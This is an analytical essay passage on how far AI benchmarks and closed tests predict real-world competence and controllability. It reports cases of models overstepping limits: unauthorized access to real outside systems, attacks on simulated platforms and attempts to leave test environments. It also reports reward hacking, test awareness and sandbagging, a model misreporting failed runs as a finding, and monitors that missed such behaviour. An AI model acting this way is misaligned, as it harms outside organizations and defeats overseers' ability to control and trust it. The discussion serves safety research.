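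How easily work can be checked is the better guide to where AI does well at present. The two explanations overlap, because an easy check requires someone to have fixed a standard of success. But they lead to different predictions about work like TasteVal's, which has a fixed standard but an open-ended set of approaches, and the results fit the explanation based on checking better. A small world fixes both a standard of success and a complete list of possibilities, and the standard seems to matter more to AI's performance.

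There is much less evidence about work that is hard to check. It comes mostly from TASTE, a small benchmark on which people also disagreed. Success in such work is also inherently hard to document, so a model might already give good advice about which research to pursue without anyone being able to prove it. The poor results on TASTE are therefore weaker evidence that models cannot do this work than the results in mathematics are that they can do mathematics. They still suggest that skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although Baig and colleagues point out that both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

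Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding, a task much like Savage's picnic. How long that gap could last depends partly on whether people can make more kinds of work easy to check. Mathematics became easy to check only because people spent years building Lean and Mathlib. Anyone can check a wedding plan against a venue's price and capacity, but the couple may not know what they want until they see it.

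## Performance in paid work and deployed systems

Paid work mixes problems that are easy to check with judgments that depend on what a client or manager wants. If benchmark scores are good evidence of open-ended competence, the models that lead on benchmarks should also do well at ordinary jobs. Researchers have studied this by measuring the length of the tasks AI can finish, how much it speeds up skilled workers, and how often its work matches a professional's.

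### Time horizons

METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The model itself may need only a few minutes.

According to a review of METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed the tasks by hiring people to attempt them, paying extra for speed or success. It ignored attempts in which people gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours. It then took the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. METR gave the same tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025, with no time limit.

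METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes people a time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the curve gives the model a chance of success of

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. Suppose *h* is two hours and *b* is 0.86. The model then has an 80 percent chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 23 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

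The 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months over the period METR studied. It was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* said recent progress might have been faster than the long-term trend. In February 2026 METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours.

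That interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR needed to build much longer ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of new measurements, says that some models may appear late or not at all. The February figure is therefore a poor guide to the models released in the fall.

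Most of these tasks are small worlds. To check how much this matters, METR rated tasks in its 2025 paper on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task, whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the solver has to search for relevant information. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of similar length, but they improved at about the same rate on both, which is evidence that progress is not confined to the tidiest problems. The finding may not extend to very ill-defined work, however, because no task scored above 8 out of 16, and METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

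### Do AI tools speed up experienced programmers?

In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed the cut had been 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent).

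The result surprised many people because the leading models could already do software tasks that took people most of an hour. But METR had timed its benchmark tasks with people who were mostly new to the code, whereas these developers knew their projects very well and needed less help. Their code also had to meet standards for style, testing and documentation that an automatic score may leave out. In the terms of Grant and Quiggin's theorem, the benchmark omitted factors related to how useful the AI was.

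The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began a larger one later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Returning developers now worked an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

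METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial left out much of the work where AI was most useful. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some refused to join and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help.

METR also tried to estimate time savings from transcripts of people's work with coding agents, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. But this method depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without it, and the first trial showed how unreliable such guesses can be.

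### Tests built from real jobs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work than programming. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a spreadsheet of prices and some international standards that the manager must find online.

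Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest official score in February 2026. The experts preferred its work in 60 percent of comparisons and called another 14 percent ties. The tasks took professionals an average of seven hours.

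The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. The projects include a 3D model and animations of a pair of earbuds, interior designs for an apartment, and a musical arrangement for specified instruments. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project and earned about $600. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

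When the index came out, the best AI agent reached that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. By February 2026 the top score was 4 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Better harnesses may explain some of this rise. The first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software, and the newer models also had stronger supporting software. But a better harness was not enough by itself. Brand and Burnham note that Opus 4.5 scored only 4 percent after the developers had fixed the worst of these problems.

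The index's projects come from real clients, which may make them harder than GDPval's tasks, but they are also four times as long and mostly require images, video or sound, which models handle less well than text. Both tests supply a clear brief and the necessary files. The 70-point gap between the best scores in February therefore doesn't measure the difference between small and large worlds, but it does show that a model can match professionals at one broad collection of well-defined jobs while failing almost completely at another.

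In both tests, the AI gets one written request and delivers one set of files, whereas in ordinary work a client often finds out what she wants by rejecting a draft. The tasks also leave out the company policies and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind. Brand and Burnham expect that even a model with nearly perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them, because people would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

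### Can AI do Epoch's work?

Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch AI's researchers tested six models on 11 tasks from the researchers' own jobs, where they knew what good work looks like. The tasks included graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

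*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected every piece of the models' work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier requirements, so the average doesn't mean Epoch could hand over 65 percent of the work.

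The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it studied many examples but included too much information. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models under study too few tokens to finish, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

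Closed tests seldom reveal mistakes like Astra's. The experiment ran and produced numbers, and no score indicated that anything was wrong. A careful researcher would have wondered why so many answers were missing. In TasteVal, where models designed experiments better than experts did, every experiment returned a score that would have exposed a bad setup.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reached the same verdict on better models. Neither of the two met Epoch's standard for employees, although they had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four other models also fell short. Even the best general benchmark score therefore does not guarantee acceptable work at one small research organization.

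The table compares the three tests, with the latest scores given above.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Finished freelance projects | Tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly |
| Standard of judgment | Experts compare the result with a professional's | Evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's | Epoch's requirements for employees |
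| Meaning of the score | Share of comparisons won or tied | Share of projects at least as good | Average share of requirements met |
| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 65% (October 2026) |
| What was tidied up | Clear brief, supplied files, no client to consult | Clear brief, supplied files, no client to consult | Tasks chosen in advance, no colleagues to consult |

Epoch's results are the closest of the three to open-ended work, but they come from only 11 tasks. They also exclude a simple chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score will understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

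The business professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, took a more favorable view. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. The two assessments are compatible, because a model may be as good as an expert at most of the tasks in a job and still fail at the job if the remaining tasks are essential and nobody else does them.

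### A model's best answer and its usual answer

Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

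The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Their calculated chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 86 percent.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
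| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Most benchmarks report something like the first column, which measures success on a single try. An employer who wants to leave a model unsupervised should care more about the last column, which requires every answer to be right. Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column but 29 points behind in the last.

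The table also shows two kinds of unreliability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get 16 answers right in a row only 0.978¹⁶ = 70 percent of the time. It actually does so 92 percent of the time because it nearly always fails on the same few questions, so asking it again hardly helps. GPT-6 Luna's errors are much more erratic, so a second try often produces the right answer, but someone still has to recognize it.

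About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the strictest measure from 55 to 97.5 percent in math and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent in vision. In another 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, much as the Pong agents kept relying on a cue that the researchers had removed.

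These error rates are higher than we should expect in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. People working without tools answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got, and nobody tested how consistent people were.

But people and models do badly at different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and much better on counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models did poorly. A company's procedures for catching mistakes were designed around the mistakes people make, so they may miss errors that no employee would think to look for.

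### Small errors in long tasks

A long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model makes a serious error on a share *e* of them, errors are independent and a single one ruins the result. The chance of success is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

A model with a 1 percent chance of failing at each step completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. If the chance falls to 0.1 percent, it completes the task about 90 percent of the time. The longest task it can finish at least half the time also becomes ten times as long, even though accuracy on a benchmark of single steps rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

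A model can also succeed more often by repairing its mistakes. If it notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, the chance of success becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

| Errors per step | Share repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% | 69 |
| 1% | 50% | 61% | 138 |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.1% | None | 90% | 693 |
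| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 6,931 |

By this calculation, repairing nine errors out of ten is as good as making a tenth as many. The ability to repair errors is one reason AI does so well at programming, where a failed test reveals a mistake and the programmer can undo it. An agent that sends a wrong invoice or deletes a customer's records may not be able to undo the damage, and in that case *r* is zero however quickly it notices the mistake.

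Repairs are also less likely when a model's errors are systematic. A model that misreads a chart will probably misread it again when it checks its work. A second model may not help much, because models from different companies often fail on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues describe one question that 15 of the 18 models failed, though they did well on three nearly identical ones. In its faulty experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra saw an error but misunderstood it, and built a conclusion on it instead of repairing it.

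The same reasoning applies to time horizons. If a model had a constant chance of a fatal error per hour of human work, a 50 percent horizon of 14.5 hours would imply a 99 percent horizon of about 13 minutes. The real decline in success rate seems less regular, probably because tasks of the same length differ a good deal in difficulty. In METR's original study, the 80 percent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, while a constant error rate would have made it about a third. A model that can often finish nearly two days' work may therefore be unsuitable for much shorter jobs where failure is serious.

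Reliability may also improve more slowly than the best performance. Kelly and colleagues cite research by Rabanser and colleagues in which AI agents' consistency and robustness to small changes rose more slowly than their overall accuracy on several tests. A forecaster who extrapolates single-try scores could then correctly predict what models will be able to do but expect companies to let them do it unsupervised sooner than they will.

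### What slow adoption can show

The economic effects of AI have grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues think this is partly because work that meets only 65 percent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix each mistake. Once a model is good enough at a task, a company can hand the task over to it, so the economic value may jump even if the score rises gradually. This gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are misleading.

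The cost of checking affects where that point lies. Suppose an analyst needs five hours to write a report. With AI she first spends *c* hours checking its draft, and if the draft is bad she writes the report herself. If a share *p* of the drafts are good enough, she needs an average of

*c* + 5(1 − *p*)

hours per report. If checking takes one hour, the AI saves her time as long as more than 20 percent of its drafts are good. If checking takes four hours, more than 80 percent have to be good. Two companies could therefore use the same model on equally difficult work and reasonably make opposite decisions about it.

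Many other obstacles to adoption are unrelated to a model's abilities. A law may require a licensed professional to approve the work, or a company may keep its records in a form that AI agents can't reach. Managers may not know that a tool they tried a year ago has improved, and employees may have good reasons not to help automate their own jobs. These obstacles would slow the adoption of even a perfectly competent system, so slow adoption is only weak evidence that models are incapable.

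An organization's decision not to automate work is stronger evidence of the models' limits when other obstacles to automation are small. Epoch's staff study AI for a living, follow new models closely and need no license to publish a chart. They started to automate chart-making once a model was good enough at it, so their decision not to hand over the rest of their work probably reflects the models' limits.

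Wide use does not prove competence either. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and they would presumably have kept using it. Finding out whether a deployed system does good work requires measuring the work itself.

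## What tests in closed environments show about controllability

Controllability is how reliably people can direct, correct or stop a system. A highly capable system can still be hard to control. Developers test both capability and controllability in closed environments, but the restrictions affect the two tests differently. A fixed set of legal moves makes it easy to measure how well a program plays, but it also removes nearly every opportunity to do harm.

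### Where a chess engine's safety comes from

A superhuman chess engine is harmless because its only possible actions are legal moves, and the worst it can do is lose a game. The same would be true of an engine whose training had gone badly wrong. The safety comes from the limits on what the engine's outputs can affect, so we learn nothing about the engine itself from its harmlessness.

Chess engines have been superhuman for decades without hurting anyone, but that is no reason to expect powerful AI agents to be safe. Chess engines can only choose moves in a game, so they have had no opportunity to do harm.

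Superhuman skill in a closed environment also doesn't necessarily make a system hard to control. People can't beat the best chess engines but can easily control them, because skill at choosing moves doesn't help an engine stop anyone from turning it off. A weak system isn't necessarily safe either. An incompetent agent with permission to delete a company's records can do more damage than a brilliant one that can only suggest moves.

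Language models that run code, send messages and use websites are much less confined. Their safety depends partly on which of the available actions they tend to take, and developers can learn this only by giving them some opportunity to misbehave.

### Keeping the skill and missing the goal

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level.

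This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent's skill carries over to a new situation but the agent pursues a goal its developers did not intend. During training, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right end produced the same behavior and reward, so the developers could not have distinguished them from training scores.

Training on more levels of the same kind does not solve the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a standard agent that still moved to the right, past the coin, after training on 100,000 levels. Agents had needed only a tenth as many to play new and familiar Procgen levels equally well. Varying the coin's position does help, but the designer must first suspect that the position matters. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication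 in which placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make an agent seek it anywhere in the level.

Language models can also carry unwanted habits from training into new situations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developers did not intend. When they gave it a security exercise that it could not complete honestly, it carried out a simulated attack on an outside platform in 38 percent of runs to get the answer. None of the eight ordinary models in the comparison did so. Unlike the CoinRun agents, this model had learned its habit from a faulty reward.

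### The off-switch game

If an agent might have the wrong goal, people need to be able to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), worked out when an agent has a reason to let them. In their model, a robot wants to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It is considering an action that would be worth U to the person, and it has three options:

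- act immediately, which is worth the expected value of U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off

If the person knows U and chooses correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is worth at least as much to the robot as either alternative. It is worth strictly more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

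Suppose the robot gives an action an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting is worth 8, because the person prevents the bad outcome.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.2 × ε × (−20) = 8 − 12ε

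The robot should wait as long as the person's error rate, ε, is below 1/3. If the robot is more confident that acting is safe, the person has to be more reliable for waiting to be worthwhile. When the robot gives the bad outcome a probability of only 1 percent, acting immediately is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so it should wait only if the person errs less than about 2 percent of the time.

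Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that the argument fails when the robot's model of human preferences is wrong. The robot has a reason to obey a stop command only because the command gives it information about what people want. Suppose the action would be bad because of a side effect that the programmers left out of the model, so the robot gives the value −20 a probability of zero. It then expects 10 from acting and only 10(1 − ε) from waiting. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot will conclude that she is making a mistake, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

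The proof therefore applies to a small world in which the robot's list of possible human preferences includes the true ones. The robot loses its reason to obey when that list is incomplete, which is when people are most likely to need the off switch. Carey concluded that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly.

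The person's knowledge may be incomplete too. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who asks a decision aid which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The aid correctly recommends the shorter path, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker could have refused the recommendation but had no reason to. Being able to veto each action gives people much less control when they can't tell which actions to veto.

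### Models that recognize tests

Developers have to find out by experiment how current language models behave, because these models are not built like the robot in the off-switch game. A common method is to put a model in a simulated workplace. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which four models worked as research assistants at a simulated AI company. The researchers examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use.

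Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this using records from both tests and real use. If one record of each kind were picked at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent.

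Recognizing a test can make a model behave worse, though the usual worry is that a model will behave well only when it recognizes one. According to PulseAugur's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of the company's research, Gemini's rate of unethical actions sometimes rose when it took a scenario for a game or a simulation without consequences. People likewise drive more carefully than usual during a driving test and less carefully in a racing game. In terms of Grant and Quiggin's conditions, a simulation leaves out a factor that may affect a model's behavior, namely whether the consequences are real.

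Recognition of tests also matters when measuring dangerous abilities, because a model that knows it is being tested could deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance and test awareness in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its separate alignment assessment covers cheating and overreach. In tests for cheating and overreach, good behavior is reassuring only to the extent that the model believed the scenario was real.

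One way to check whether a model recognizes a test is to read what it writes while it reasons. But as Anthropic points out, language models don't always put all their thinking into words, so a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

### A simulation that was real

In 2026, several Claude models harmed real systems during what were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in a review of test records, in which a model gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. In each exercise, the model had to find information hidden on a target machine. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

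| Model | How it interpreted its surroundings | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong evidence against this | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | A replica of the internet | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

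Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident out of context, the copies classified 79 percent of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. It explained signs of reality as details of an elaborate simulation. The internal research model behaved similarly, though less extremely. It had treated 31 percent of its test results as signs of a real system, while a separate copy classified 66 percent of them that way.

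The researchers also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. When they gave the model clearer signs that the target was real, just before it committed to a harmful plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of replays.

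These replays changed Anthropic's interpretation. In July it had concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements, and attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. Tests of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that the model was less sure than it sounded, but Anthropic considered them inconclusive.

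The models responded to some attempts at control. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unaltered replays. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23 percent, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays when the latest message reminded it which systems were part of the exercise, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since reading the reminder. An instruction that works in a short test may become less effective during hours of independent work.

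Some of the models had no good way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise when the target became unreachable, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. In replays where researchers gave the internal research model a permitted way out, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been properly isolated. But a model can also get access to real systems without a faulty boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

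Training may have contributed in much the same way as in CoinRun. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and in a small fraction of training episodes Mythos 5 justified reckless actions by correctly noting that a website was fake. Anthropic suggests that its models may have become biased toward assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain. If so, "this is a simulation" was a pattern that held in training but not outside it, like the coin's position at the right end of the level. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and the rate of biased reasoning did not rise during training.

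### Bad behavior is stronger evidence than good behavior

If a system misbehaves in a closed test, we know it will misbehave under at least some conditions. Good behavior shows less, because it may depend on conditions that hold only in the test. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record until an adversary steered it into positions it had rarely encountered.

Even without such a change in conditions, a model that passes every test may still fail in rare cases. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of situations of a certain kind, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent trials, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At that rate, a million similar uses would produce about 10,000 failures. This calculation applies only to situations like those in the trials.

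After the incidents, Anthropic ran three kinds of simulated tests inspired by them and by a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a security exercise | Attempt to leave a test environment during other technical work | Attack on a simulated outside platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
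| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Good behavior in one scenario did not reliably predict good behavior in another, even though the same company had designed all three to test for related failures. A developer who had run only the last test would have found nothing wrong with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 had a perfect record in the second test but did something severely harmful in one-third of the security exercises.

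Anthropic's tests before release had a similar weakness. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early forms of exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably made the model more prone to misbehave.

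A model that behaves badly in a simulation may be playing along with a story, and no one gets hurt, which is a serious objection to treating the behavior as strong evidence. In Anthropic's simulated security exercises, the model correctly treated the situation as fake in some way in every run with severe harm. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behavior, so the 82 percent failure rate is not a reasonable estimate for ordinary use.

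This objection weakens the evidence about how often a model would do harm and about what it would do if it were sure that people would suffer. But a model that is willing to act recklessly in a simulation is dangerous if it can't reliably tell when it is in one. This combination occurred in the incidents. A failure in a test is therefore good evidence that a tendency exists, as long as the tendency is described accurately, including what the model believed when it acted.

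Good behavior is sometimes strong evidence. If a CoinRun agent collects coins all over the level, we can be fairly sure that it isn't just running to the right end. The test is informative because it distinguishes the intended goal from a specific alternative. A similar test for a language model would need a situation where a well-behaved model and a reckless one act differently. It would also need to be realistic enough that the model doesn't behave well merely because it recognizes the test.

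### More varied tests and monitoring in use

Developers can narrow the gap by testing conditions that earlier tests omitted. Anthropic had never given its models a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has since added one, and is adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of turns and tasks that are impossible as specified. More varied training can also help. A version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider set of alignment exercises had an average biased-reasoning score of 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

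Realistic tests are harder to build than varied ones. Language models write the simulated people's messages, and the model being tested may detect this. Replaying records of real incidents avoids part of the problem, but the model being tested then has to continue from another model's actions, which may affect what it does next.

Monitoring a model in use avoids the question of whether a test is realistic, because it covers the model's actual work. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behavior in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews records afterward would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50 percent.

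Removing the reasoning does not always work, however. The same monitor flagged the internal research model only because the model's reasoning eventually identified the harm. When the monitor was given only the actions and their results, it flagged nothing. Reviewing each record both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.

Monitoring also gives evidence only about situations that have already come up, and reviewing an action afterward is too late if it can't be undone. A developer can block some of these actions until a person approves them, which restores part of the boundary that makes a chess engine safe. This works best for actions that are easy to list in advance, such as deleting records or making payments.

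## How much a test result should move a forecast

How much a test result should change a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If an incompetent system would pass a test almost as often as a competent one, a pass should hardly change the forecast, however impressive it looks.

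### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Bayes' rule then becomes

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that a new AI system has open-ended competence. Because competence comes in degrees, she picks a threshold, such as running a small company as well as a typical manager. The numbers are illustrative.

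If the system masters a game it trained on, the forecaster learns very little. She thinks 90 percent of competent systems would do this, and 80 percent of systems that aren't competent would too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.28 and her probability rises from 20 to 22 percent.

Suppose instead that the system learns unseen games in as few moves as people need, which she would expect from 80 percent of competent systems and 20 percent of the others. The ratio is 4, so her odds rise to 1 and her probability to 50 percent. If 20 out of 100 systems are competent, 16 of those 20 would pass, as would 16 of the other 80, so half of the systems that pass would be competent.

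| Test | Pass rate if competent | Pass rate if not | Her probability after a pass | Her probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A game the system trained on | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Unseen games, at human efficiency | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Unseen games, after training on similar ones | 80% | 50% | 29% | 9% |

Failing at the familiar game would change her forecast more than passing would, because a bad system could also pass such an easy test.

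GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 belongs somewhere between the last two rows, because outsiders don't know how much practice it had on similar games. If the forecaster thinks the two rows are equally likely to apply, she should average their pass rates for incompetent systems, which gives 35 percent. The ratio is then about 2.3, and a pass raises her forecast to 36 percent.

Her starting point matters too. The same ratio of 4 raises a forecast of 5 percent to 17 percent, and a forecast of 50 percent to 80 percent. People who agree completely about a test can therefore still disagree about the system. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up given various hypothetical test results, to find out where such disagreements come from. Asking beforehand also makes it harder for people to reinterpret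 a result afterward.

Some tests are much more informative when a system passes than when it fails. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed giving an AI system only the science known before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's results of 1905, according to a Chinese report by 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Suppose 5 percent of competent systems would pass, and 0.1 percent of the others would. A pass would raise the forecaster's probability that a system is competent from 20 to 93 percent, but a failure would lower it only to 19 percent, since very few competent people could have done what Einstein did. The test would lose its value if later physics leaked into the training data.

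### Practice, selection and repetition

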